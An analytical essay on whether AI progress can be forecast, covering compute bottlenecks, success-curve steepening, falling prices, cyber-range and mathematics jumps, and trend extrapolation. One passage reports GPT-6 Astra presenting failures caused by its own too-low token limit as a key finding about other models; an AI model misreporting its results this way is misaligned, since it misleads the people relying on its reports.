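Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending and staffing of four leading AI developers. When they used total research compute as the input, σ was well above 1, meaning that labour and compute substitute for each other easily. They then replaced total compute with the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest models. That number grows much more slowly because the largest models keep getting bigger, and the resulting estimate of σ was close to zero. The same data therefore support either an explosion or a hard ceiling, depending on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

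METR's assessment provides some newer evidence. Davidson argues that doubling the pace without hitting a compute bottleneck rules out the strongest versions of the objection. This is consistent with the table, since a σ of 0.5 allows methods to improve at most twice as fast and Cotra's calculation requires them to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. But a slightly higher ceiling would not have been detected yet, and Davidson considers such later bottlenecks the most plausible kind. An overall speed-up of only 1.3 would also fit under the ceiling of 2. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. According to Mowshowitz, however, Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks.

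AI might also make better use of existing compute by choosing experiments that reveal more per unit of compute. Doubling the efficiency of experiments would have the same effect as doubling compute, raising the ceiling at σ = 0.5 from 2 to 4. It would help less if important new methods work only at a scale that researchers haven't yet reached, as Davidson suggests might happen, because choosing small experiments better cannot show what happens in a training run that needs more compute than anyone has.

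Some researchers expect a much longer wait. Ege Erdil, interviewed on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025, argued that AI able to replace remote workers entirely was still decades away. The wait could be long even with a real speed-up at Anthropic, if that speed-up is mostly a single step or the remaining research is much harder to automate. Cotra replies to such forecasts that acceleration may compound, and that extending the current trend leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's findings convinced Davidson that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderately raised his estimate of the chance that progress will then keep accelerating with compute held fixed.

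### When leaders pull away

Feedback could also change the shape of a profile if developers had different levels of capability. A plot of the share of developers that have reached each level, with capability on a logarithmic axis, falls from left to right like a success curve, with the leaders at the right-hand end. The curve would steepen if the followers moved faster than the leaders and caught up with them.

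Suppose that every developer obeys the same growth equation, and that the leader is 12 months ahead of a follower with half its capability. The follower then repeats the leader's progress exactly 12 months later, but the leader's advantage in capability depends on ε:

| Month | Leader's advantage if ε = −0.5 | If ε = 0 | If ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 12 | 1.7 times | 2 times | 2.9 times |
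| 24 | 1.5 times | 2 times | 11.7 times |

Positive feedback makes the leader move faster than the developers behind it, so the profile spreads out, as in an expansion wave. The profile steepens only if ε is negative, which means that AI research is slowing down. Even then it never becomes vertical, because a developer's speed in this model depends only on the capability it has reached. A follower that reaches the leader's old position advances just as the leader did and stays 12 months behind. In a Burgers wave, different heights pass through the same place at different speeds, so those behind can catch up.

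Followers can do better than this by copying. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic caught up with OpenAI by adopting a type of training OpenAI had already used, then moved ahead. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence also assumes that other developers could move faster if they knew what Anthropic knows. Copying would bunch developers together and steepen the profile, but a follower gains only from the methods it can copy. If AI systems do more of the research inside companies that keep their methods secret, followers will have less to copy just as feedback begins to favour the leader.

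The same can happen between kinds of work. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration since 2024 may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify. Much of AI research is programming, where a computer can often check the result. If automated research mainly improves AI at such tasks, AI will keep improving fastest where it is already strongest, and the gaps between its abilities will widen.

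## Why AI progress has no single governing speed

A physicist can calculate when a sound wave will break because the formula c₀ + βu gives each part's speed. The AI equivalent would be a rule that gives the speed of each point on a success curve from its success rate alone, regardless of how developers train the next models.

### What pushes a success curve forward

Let x_p be the task length, counted in doublings, at which AI succeeds with probability p. Developers move this point by increasing several inputs, including training compute, data, better methods, reinforcement learning and the compute a model uses while it works on a task. As a rough approximation,

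$$\frac{dx_p}{dt} = \sum_i s_i(p)\,g_i(t)$$

where g_i is the growth rate of input i in doublings per year, and s_i(p) is the number of doublings of task length that each doubling of the input adds at level p. A governing speed exists only if this sum depends on p and nothing else.

The growth rates depend on other things. A developer's budget and the supply of chips and electricity determine how fast training compute grows. The pace of better methods depends on research. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues cite an estimate that they make training about three times as efficient each year, which has the same effect as tripling compute. Combining that figure with Microsoft AI's scaling law and three assumed budgets gives very different speeds for the same model:

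| Assumed yearly growth in training compute | Yearly growth in effective compute | Yearly fall in loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 times | 18% |
| 2 times | 6 times | 27% |
| 4 times | 12 times | 36% |

A good score can attract customers and investors who pay for more compute, and AI now also does part of the research. Both effects depend on how good the best models are overall, so neither gives the 80% point a different speed from the 20% point.

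The comparison still works if only budgets change. Suppose the 80% and 20% points would meet after two years, but a developer halves the growth of every input. Both points move half as fast and meet after four years. The inputs will have grown by the same total amount by then, so a forecaster could still use the breaking-time formula by measuring time in doublings of effective compute, with only the calendar date uncertain.

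No change of clock can correct for a changing mix of inputs, because different inputs can favour different levels. In Mertens and colleagues' data, for example, model size seemed to favour short tasks.

### Equal scores, different speeds

Two models with the same loss can improve by different amounts when given the same increase in data or parameters. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted gives a loss of 1.99 both for Gopher and for a model with 12 billion parameters trained on 1.8 trillion tokens. Gopher has plenty of parameters but too little data, while the smaller model's penalties for limited parameters and limited data are more balanced.

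| Model | Loss | Fall in loss from doubling the data | Fall in loss from doubling the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) | 1.99 | 0.044 | 0.011 |
| Smaller model (12 billion parameters, 1.8 trillion tokens) | 1.99 | 0.027 | 0.032 |

In a Burgers wave, two points at the same height always have the same speed, but two AI models with the same loss can develop differently afterward because they may have reached that loss in different ways.

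The value of a new method can also depend on how much compute a developer has. Suppose a method raises the exponent in Microsoft AI's scaling law from 0.177 to 0.2 without changing the loss at 10²² operations. To match a training run of C operations that uses the new method, a developer with the old one would need more compute by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{C}{10^{22}}\right)^{0.2/0.177\,-\,1}$$

The method gives no benefit at 10²² operations, but it is equivalent to a 1.8-fold increase in compute at 10²⁴ and a 3.3-fold increase at 10²⁶, so a single yearly rate of algorithmic progress can't describe its effect. The benefit depends on the compute used in training, and a developer who reached the same loss with less compute, by using better data, would benefit less. Larger training runs usually produce better models, so the benefit still tends to grow with capability, much as a wave's speed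 rises with its height in the steepening model.

Reinforcement learning adds another input that the loss doesn't capture, and it works best where a computer can check the answer. Developers choose which subjects to apply it to. Run-time compute is even less tied to a model's level, because a user can increase it without new training. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) mentions that OpenAI reportedly spent $3,000 running a model to achieve a breakthrough on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. The paper cites earlier work in which scores rise with the logarithm of run-time compute until a test becomes too easy. The same model can therefore have several success curves, one for each limit on run-time compute.

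### Do prices fall faster at higher levels?

The best evidence that speed depends on capability level comes from prices. When the best available test score is plotted against the price of using a model, the curve moves towards lower prices over time. High scores cost more than low ones. If their prices fall faster, the gap narrows and the curve steepens.

Epoch AI used six benchmarks to measure how quickly the price per token of matching a given model's score fell. The rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. It was 40-fold for GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions.

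Score level alone doesn't explain the differences. Epoch AI's fitted prices imply that on GPQA Diamond, the price fell 47-fold a year for a score of 50%, 870-fold for 53% and 250-fold for 56%. On HumanEval, a programming test, the price of a 67% score fell 36-fold a year from March 2023. The price of a 71% score fell only 9-fold a year from June 2023, partly because a much cheaper model had just reached that score and the trend excludes the earlier drop.

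Sorting the 21 trends by starting date works much better:

| Start of trend | Number of trends | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 to June 2023 | 11 | 9- to 76-fold |
| November 2023 | 5 | 36- to 240-fold |
| May and June 2024 | 5 | 180- to 870-fold |

Date and level are hard to separate, though, because each trend starts when a model first reaches the score, and models reach high scores later than low ones. The fastest trends are also short. The 870-fold figure comes from four models released over seven months, during which the fitted price fell 53-fold. Epoch AI doubts that such rates will last.

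How fast prices fall also depends on the benchmark. The price of matching GPT-4 Turbo's November 2023 performance fell 36-fold a year on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and 240-fold a year on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The model and starting date were the same for both, so they can't explain the difference.

Gundlach and colleagues used more consistent data. They covered April 2024 to late 2025, included almost ten times as many models per benchmark, and calculated the cost of running a whole test instead of the price per token. This matters because reasoning models can be cheap per token but use many more tokens. Their main regression was

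$$\log P = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln\frac{S}{1-S} + \beta_2 t$$

where P is the price of running the test, S the score and t time. They found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year at a given score. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, they had so few data that prices might not have fallen at all.

This equation assumes that prices fall at the same rate, β₂, for every score, so it can't detect steepening. Gundlach and colleagues therefore also fitted separate trends for different ranges of GPQA Diamond scores. Prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest range and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. Differences in starting date are less likely to explain this gap, because the dataset covers only about a year and a half.

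Steepening requires this pattern. If a score in the top range cost 100 times as much as one in the bottom range, their prices would meet after about 19 months at these rates. A tiny increase in spending would then buy a very large increase in score. From then on, the price of the lower score would have to fall faster than before, because any model that achieves the high score also achieves the low one.

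The cause is less clear. In mid-2025, Gundlach and colleagues analyzed open-weight models, which any company can run and sell, so competition keeps their prices close to costs. These prices fell 7- to 28-fold a year, at fairly similar rates for strong and weak models. They concluded that the most dramatic declines in the wider market probably came from increased competition. But their November 2025 paper, which used more data, found that prices fell faster for better models even among open-weight ones, so competition can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that developers of strong models may have relied more on *distillation*, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, and *mixture of experts*, which uses only part of a network for each token.

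Low scores may also have become cheap first. Epoch AI's data include a striking example from December 2024, when Microsoft released a small model called Phi 4. These were the lowest prices per million tokens for reaching each score on GPQA Diamond:

| Score | November 2024 | After Phi 4 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | $0.13 | $0.12 | $0.12 |
| 50% | $2.19 | $0.12 | $0.12 |
| 53% | $2.19 | $0.12 | $0.12 |
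| 56% | $2.19 | $2.19 | $0.18 |

A single release cut the price of a 50% score 18-fold and barely changed the price of a 33% score. The price-score curve had vertical steps both before and after the release because each model has one price and one score, so the steps aren't evidence of a shock. The 50% price probably fell further because it was still far above the cost of running a small model, while the 33% price was already close to it. If so, the speed at which a score's price falls depends on how far the price is above that cost, and the 50% price will fall more slowly now that it is also close to it.

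Prices are evidence that some capability levels have moved faster than others, in the order that steepening requires, but they don't establish a fixed rule. They also measure how cheaply people can get abilities that AI already has, and the most capable models may not follow the same pattern.

### Fast and slow kinds of work

Speeds also differ between kinds of work. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all in programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately targeted. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models no access to external tools. Only about a year of the test's data predates reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a change.

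METR's November 2026 update included work whose quality a computer can't easily check. According to Newsroom America, models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing new AI evaluations a year ago, and now rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". So judgement is improving, but two verbal ratings don't give a speed that can be compared with a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

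Epoch AI has also tried to automate its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Human reviewers usually judged the results against a list of requirements, and the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of them on average. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic in Epoch's style, it made a cluttered chart with too much information.

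Fable 5.1 could already make an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round with six models, including the two in its title, and again none met the standard for employees.

These tests measure AI's current ability better than its rate of improvement. A model could be weak at judgement and still improve at it quickly. Data from inside AI companies come closer to measuring speed. Naam calculates that at 80% success, horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured for the same models on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap and the slow growth of OpenAI's own horizon suggest slower progress on real work, although the tasks differ in more ways than how easy they are to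 check.

### Could one scale cover every ability?

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this, and the differences between fields that it leaves out can be small. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. The best models have gained about 14 points a year on the index, so if both fields advance at that rate, the six-point difference amounts to about five months of progress, which a forecaster could ignore for many purposes.

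Small differences can still change which model is best. Fable 5.1 scores 167 in software engineering, ahead of GPT-6 Astra, but has a lower overall score. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split across 206 tasks from 11 fields, where GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. The index also probably works best for the abilities that benchmarks measure, and the two models that Epoch scored highest both fell short of its standard for staff.

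But even a perfect scale would measure only how capable each model is, not how fast the next one will improve. Gains on the index sped up when reasoning training arrived, and the models' scores didn't cause that change. Developers with equally capable models can also improve at different speeds. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, the same as Fable 5.1 in Mantell and Stewart's figures. (Lee gives Fable 5.1 164, so differences of a point or two mean little.) Gemini was closer to the leaders than at any time since February, so the gap had grown and then shrunk within eight months.

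Evidence that one general factor explains nearly all differences in AI performance would count against steepening. In the simplest single-scale model, AI systems differ only in ability and share the same slope, β, so the success curve keeps its shape as it advances. For the curve to steepen, β would also have to grow, and a forecaster would need a second number to describe each system.

### A job that needs two skills

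Most jobs need several abilities at once, so their automation depends on more than one speed. Consider an invented job that needs both coding and judgement. Before AI can do it, the horizon for coding has to double six more times and the horizon for judgement three more times. If coding doubles every four months and judgement every nine, coding is ready after 24 months and judgement after 27. AI can do the job only when both are ready:

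$$T = \max(n_1 d_1,\; n_2 d_2)$$

where n is the number of doublings that a skill still needs and d its doubling time.

| Doubling time for coding | Doubling time for judgement | Coding ready | Judgement ready | AI can do the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 9 months | month 24 | month 27 | month 27 |
| 4 months | 8 months | month 24 | month 24 | month 24 |
| 4 months | 7 months | month 24 | month 21 | month 24 |
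| 3 months | 9 months | month 18 | month 27 | month 27 |
| 5 months | 9 months | month 30 | month 27 | month 30 |

In the first row, coding improves more than twice as fast as judgement, but judgement sets the date because it reaches the required level last. Shortening coding's doubling time to three months makes no difference. Lengthening it to five months adds six months to the time coding needs, because coding has further to go than judgement. Coding then finishes three months after judgement and delays the job by that much. A forecast of the date therefore needs accurate speeds for both skills.

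In one of Epoch's staff tasks, one skill held back another. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, but it set their token limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, as Hong and colleagues describe, and better coding wouldn't have corrected that conclusion.

A slowly improving skill can also produce a jump in automation. If AI already codes well enough for a hundred different jobs but lacks the same kind of judgement for all of them, they could become automatable at almost the same time once its judgement is good enough. This could happen without any steepening, because judgement could improve at the same slow pace throughout. An index that averages coding and judgement would rise smoothly.

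### Which failures are fatal

A forecaster can work around some of these problems. If budgets change every level's speed by the same factor, the forecaster can measure progress against effective compute instead of calendar time. If coding and judgement advance separately, each can have its own success curve, and the slower one determines when a job that needs both becomes automatable. Fixing the run-time budget keeps a model from having a different curve for each budget. These adjustments require more data and make the predicted date less certain, but steepening could still occur within each curve.

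The simple formula fails because a model's progress depends on how it reached its score. Gopher and the smaller model have the same loss but respond differently to more data, so no function of the loss alone can predict their progress. Adding more quantities could help in principle, as it does for gases, which have several families of waves. But the forecaster would then need an equation for each quantity, and could no longer calculate a breaking time from the present shape of one success curve alone.

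A shift in the mix of inputs is just as serious if it changes which levels move fastest, because the curve could then stop steepening, or even flatten, before it becomes vertical. A single ability scale with a fixed β implies that all levels move at the same speed. That gives the comparison a governing speed, but the curve would not steepen.

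## Recent capability jumps and whether they could be forecast

Without a governing speed, a forecaster can't calculate when an AI success curve will become vertical. AI still made sudden gains in 2026, and three well-known cases have enough data to test the other explanations, such as all-or-nothing scoring, gaps between releases, and a real acceleration in progress.

### A network that only the newest models could break into

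The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks without human help. Its hardest network, Zero Energy, took five months to build and, unlike earlier ones, has no planted weakness. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the totals as 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to remain unsolved for much longer.

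The success rate therefore rose from zero to 100% between one model and the next. The rise was clearly large, but 11 runs are too few to establish the exact rate, since a model that succeeds 76% of the time would still succeed in all 11 about 5% of the time.

Real networks could be harder to attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes that neither people nor AI systems were responding to the attacks. A setup error also gave the models better initial access than AISI had intended. Sol attacked the same network, so these conditions don't easily explain why it failed, unless only the newer models took advantage of the error.

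The improvement was less dramatic on a broader test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on 226 security challenges. Sol solved 34 and GPT-6 Astra solved 86, a rise from 15% to 38%. If each model either always or never solves a given challenge, as is mostly true of METR's tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved at least 52 of the 192 challenges that Sol couldn't, or 27%. Zero Energy may have been another task that GPT-6 Astra could solve and Sol couldn't. A large but partial gain in ability, scored on a single pass-or-fail test, best explains the jump.

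A single pass-or-fail test has no curve that could steepen, but AISI also runs a set of smaller security tasks that does. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the 50% and 80% time horizons on these tasks were both doubling every eight months, so the curve was keeping its shape. In February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. Progress had been faster than AISI first thought, but a matching estimate for the 50% horizon is needed to tell whether the curve was steepening.

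### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) measures the jump in mathematics by counting how many of the 100 open problems mentioned most often in papers have been solved. Before 2026, mathematicians had never resolved more than four of these in a year. In the six months before December 2026, AI systems and the people working with them resolved 32, which is 16 times the record pace and more than the total for 1992 to 2025.

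A list of open problems has a built-in threshold, because mathematicians have already removed every problem they could solve. Suppose they can solve everything up to difficulty level 10, and ten open problems remain at each level above that. An AI that starts at level 0 and gains one level every three months solves nothing on the list for 30 months. It then solves ten problems every three months, although its ability rose at the same pace throughout. The threshold is real in this case, because a new proof is worth much more to mathematics than a proof of something already known.

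The count also depends on how many problems people give to AI. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI published results on 372 problems on one day in October. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly 9% of them. The model solved 63% of the 372 completely and proved special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro compute on average. A company can run thousands of such attempts at once, whereas only a limited number of mathematicians could seriously attempt a major problem.

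Steepening would be hard to test for here because no one has a good scale of difficulty for open problems. Fame doesn't work as a scale. The October results cover 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems ranked as most important. If OpenAI gave its model all 500, the model solved 18% of them but only 8% of the other 3,500, so it did better on the more important problems.

Earlier counts were only a partial warning. In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that few mathematicians had expected this so soon, but also that Olympiad problems have known answers and so were weak evidence about research. Less famous open problems were already being solved quickly. Between January 2024 and August 2025, a website that tracks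 the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from open to solved, though some of the solutions were years old (Quanta Magazine, 2026). As late as August 2026, METR (2026) thought that mathematical discovery was probably accelerating but found it hard to measure.

The best explanation is that AI was improving quickly, passed the level human mathematicians had set, and then worked through a backlog of problems at a scale people couldn't match. It is unclear how much of the jump came from ability and how much from the number of attempts. To separate them, OpenAI would have to give an older model the same 4,000 problems and the same compute.

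### Claude Mythos Preview and the gaps between releases

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview stands out both on charts of overall capability and on particular tests. It looks like a one-time step only on charts that leave out Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz compares estimates of how fast scores were rising on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimate in an Anthropic system card, a document published with a new model, was about 1.7 times the earlier pace, and it rose to about 1.9 times when more recent internal models were added.

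Gaps between releases can make faster progress look like a sudden jump. Consider a hypothetical developer whose internal models gain one index point a month for six months and two points a month after that. It releases models in months 0, 3, 6 and 12.

| Month | Best internal model | Best public model | Early trend continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
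| 9 | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| 12 | 18 | 18 | 12 |

The release in month 12 is six points above the early trend. Someone who sees only public models can't tell whether the developer made a one-time leap of six points or doubled its pace in month 6. They might be able to tell from the next public release in month 15, which would score 21 after a one-time leap and 24 at the doubled pace. Someone who can see the internal model from month 9 already knows that the pace doubled, because that model scored 12 when the early trend would have given 9.

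A change in release policy can produce a step even if progress doesn't speed up. If a company has been holding back each model for six months and then releases one as soon as it is ready, the public chart gains six months of progress in a day.

The best explanation for Mythos's jump is faster progress that was visible only when models were released. There may also have been a smaller step, since a step followed by a faster trend also fits METR's chart. AISI found that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both did much better on security tasks than its trend predicted, but it couldn't tell at the time whether these results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Later results from the Astra models make a faster trend more likely.

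### Four curves that fit the same data

There is no formula for a breaking time in AI, so forecasters have to extrapolate from past trends. This works only if one trend fits the data better than the others.

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* tests whether they do. The analysis covers models up to GPT-5.2 and estimates the difficulty of each METR task together with the ability of each model, much as examiners do with students and exam questions. It then fits four curves to the growth of ability over time. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. The others are a quadratic curve, which speeds up, a power law, which can speed up or slow down, and a curve that levels off. All four fit the past about equally well, but they give very different dates for when AI will have a 50% chance of completing very long tasks:

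| Growth of ability | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks | 95% range for 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never | – |

The analysis also included a curve on which ability becomes infinite at a definite date, as in some models of AI research that speeds itself up. The data hardly changed the date from the author's initial assumption, so they contain almost no information about whether or when such a point might come.

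Even the present shape of the success curve is uncertain. The same analysis distinguishes between the task length at which a model completes a task of *average* difficulty 80% of the time and the length at which it completes a *randomly chosen* task 80% of the time. The second is much shorter because a few very hard tasks pull down the average success rate. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, these 80% horizons are about 110 minutes and 5 minutes, while METR's estimate is 42 minutes. METR staff replied that their method is closer to the second meaning. A statistician who works with METR got 80% horizons twice as long as METR's from a similar model.

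These differences would greatly change the calculated breaking time. METR's 50% horizon for Opus 4.5 was about five hours, so the gap between the 50% and 80% points is 1.4, 2.8 or 5.9 doublings, depending on which 80% horizon is right. If the gap were shrinking by one doubling a year, the curve would become vertical in about a year and a half, three years or six years.

### Forecasts overtaken within weeks

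On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The best model at the time, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, so the forecast required a little over two doublings. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra called the forecast "much too conservative" and raised the guess to over 100 hours, more than four doublings from Opus 4.5.

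The horizon estimate alone didn't justify such a large change. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, the horizon should have grown from five hours to about seven and a half in the two and a half months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the old trend was still possible. Cotra also had evidence that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and that AI agents were completing some precisely specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months.

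The original forecast also became hard to check, because METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Cotra raises the further problem that very long tasks can be divided. People can split a year-long software project into many smaller jobs, which they can't usefully do with an hour of debugging. If AI agents could reliably do two-week jobs and divide up larger projects themselves, they might be able to keep working on projects of any length. Their time horizon would then rise sharply with only a small gain in ability. Cotra doubts that this will work completely, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might take two months. A colleague of Cotra's has suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would take, which would reduce the effect.

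Other forecasters also underestimated what happened. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. People write more about surprising results than about forecasts that came true, so these examples don't prove that forecasters are always too cautious.

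### Predicting scores from smaller models

Developers can also try to predict a large model's test scores from those of smaller ones. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that scores on many tests don't improve smoothly enough for this. Even a curve that fits well can be used for prediction only if the smaller models' scores have started to rise.

Zero Energy provided no such scores. If every model so far has scored zero, an S-shaped curve fits equally well whether its rise begins with the next model or ten generations later. A forecaster could use an easier version of the test instead, but would then have to know how much harder the real one is. The difficulty of famous open problems likewise becomes clear only after someone solves them.

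An average over many tests is easier to predict because some of its scores are always changing. Forecasters could have used Anthropic's index to predict the next model's score reasonably well while the pace stayed the same. They would have missed the change of pace in late 2025 by extrapolating, and they couldn't have detected it from smaller models if it came from new training methods or from AI doing more of the research.

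### How AI Impacts measured surprises

In the late 2010s, before large language models became widespread, the research group AI Impacts studied sudden progress. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a *discontinuity* as an advance that puts some measure of progress well above its past trend. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate. Chess programs, for example, made a jump in 2007 equal to slightly more than five years of progress at the earlier rate.

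The group found that advances equal to more than about ten years of earlier progress were rare in any technology. It had confirmed around five and knew of several other likely ones. This count excludes measures that start from zero, because the first example of anything would equal infinitely many years of earlier progress.

This method gives very different results for the three recent cases. Zero Energy doesn't qualify, because earlier models had made no progress by its measure. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic's models would be about 11 months ahead of the old trend after a year, which is a small discontinuity at most. The mathematics results are much larger, since 32 problems amount to eight years of progress at the record rate of four a year, and to more than 34 years at the average rate from 1992 to 2025. However, they came from many separate results over six months, while AI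 Impacts was counting single advances.

AI Impacts also considered why AI might be more prone to discontinuities than other technologies, and found none of the arguments convincing. One argument is that humans are far more successful than other apes despite a small biological difference, so a small improvement in AI might have a similarly large effect. The group replied that evolution wasn't selecting for the things humans now excel at, and that much of our success may come from sharing ideas through language. Another is that general intelligence might depend on one simple discovery, but society has made many simple discoveries without such jumps.

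One argument that matters for the recent cases is that AI research could speed itself up. The group accepted this possibility, but replied that feedback is common and rarely becomes powerful enough to dominate. It said it would take the argument more seriously if quantitative models of the feedback suggested very fast growth. METR's work at Anthropic has since provided some measurements for such models, but not enough to settle how strong the feedback is.

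The other argument is that developers can copy an AI system many times as soon as they have it. AI Impacts answered that the copies would usually replace slightly worse software that people had also copied widely, so copying could amplify a jump but not cause one. The mathematics results fit this well, because running thousands of attempts produced so many proofs only once the model had become good enough to find them.

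AI Impacts also said it would consider further discontinuities more likely if recent AI progress included a substantial one on a measure that people had already worked hard to improve. Mathematicians have worked on famous open problems for decades, so the 2026 results appear to meet that condition, even if they didn't come from a single advance.

### What a forecaster can track

A score that gives credit for partial success can show progress long before a pass rate does. The Last Ones, an earlier AISI network, takes 32 steps to complete, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and got through 22 steps on average. If every step has the same independent chance of success and an attempt ends at the first failure, the two scores are related as follows:

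| Success rate per step | Average steps completed | Attempts that complete all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 85% | 5.6 | 0.6% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |

A model with a 90% success rate per step would fail all ten attempts about 70% of the time. In that case it would look no better than a model with an 80% rate, although it gets more than twice as far on average. AISI also plots the average number of steps against the number of tokens a model uses. On that chart, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 gets as far as Opus 4.5, which came out less than seven months earlier. A pass rate couldn't have measured that gap, because neither model completes the network.

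Time and cost remain useful measures of progress after the pass rate reaches 100%. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, but Constantin reports that the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4 hours and the median cost fell from $429 to $168.

A forecaster should also track several success rates, such as 20%, 50% and 80%, on the same tasks for each new generation of models, because a single horizon can't show whether the curve is steepening. The tasks need to include some that the best models still can't do, or the measurement will stop working when it would be most useful for checking Cotra's forecast.

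Companies can give the earliest warning of a capability jump by disclosing results from unreleased models. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major mathematical problems. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that they came from an internal version of its next major model, and that finding them took about $2,000 worth of tokens at an existing model's prices. About two months before the October release, that low cost gave reason to expect many more solutions.

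Companies choose what to disclose, though, and a list of successes doesn't show how often a model fails. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI had earlier reported a 45% success rate on open problems, compared with 9% for the 4,000 problems behind the October results. To compare one unreleased model with the next, a forecaster needs to know how many problems the company attempted, how it chose them and how much compute it used on each.
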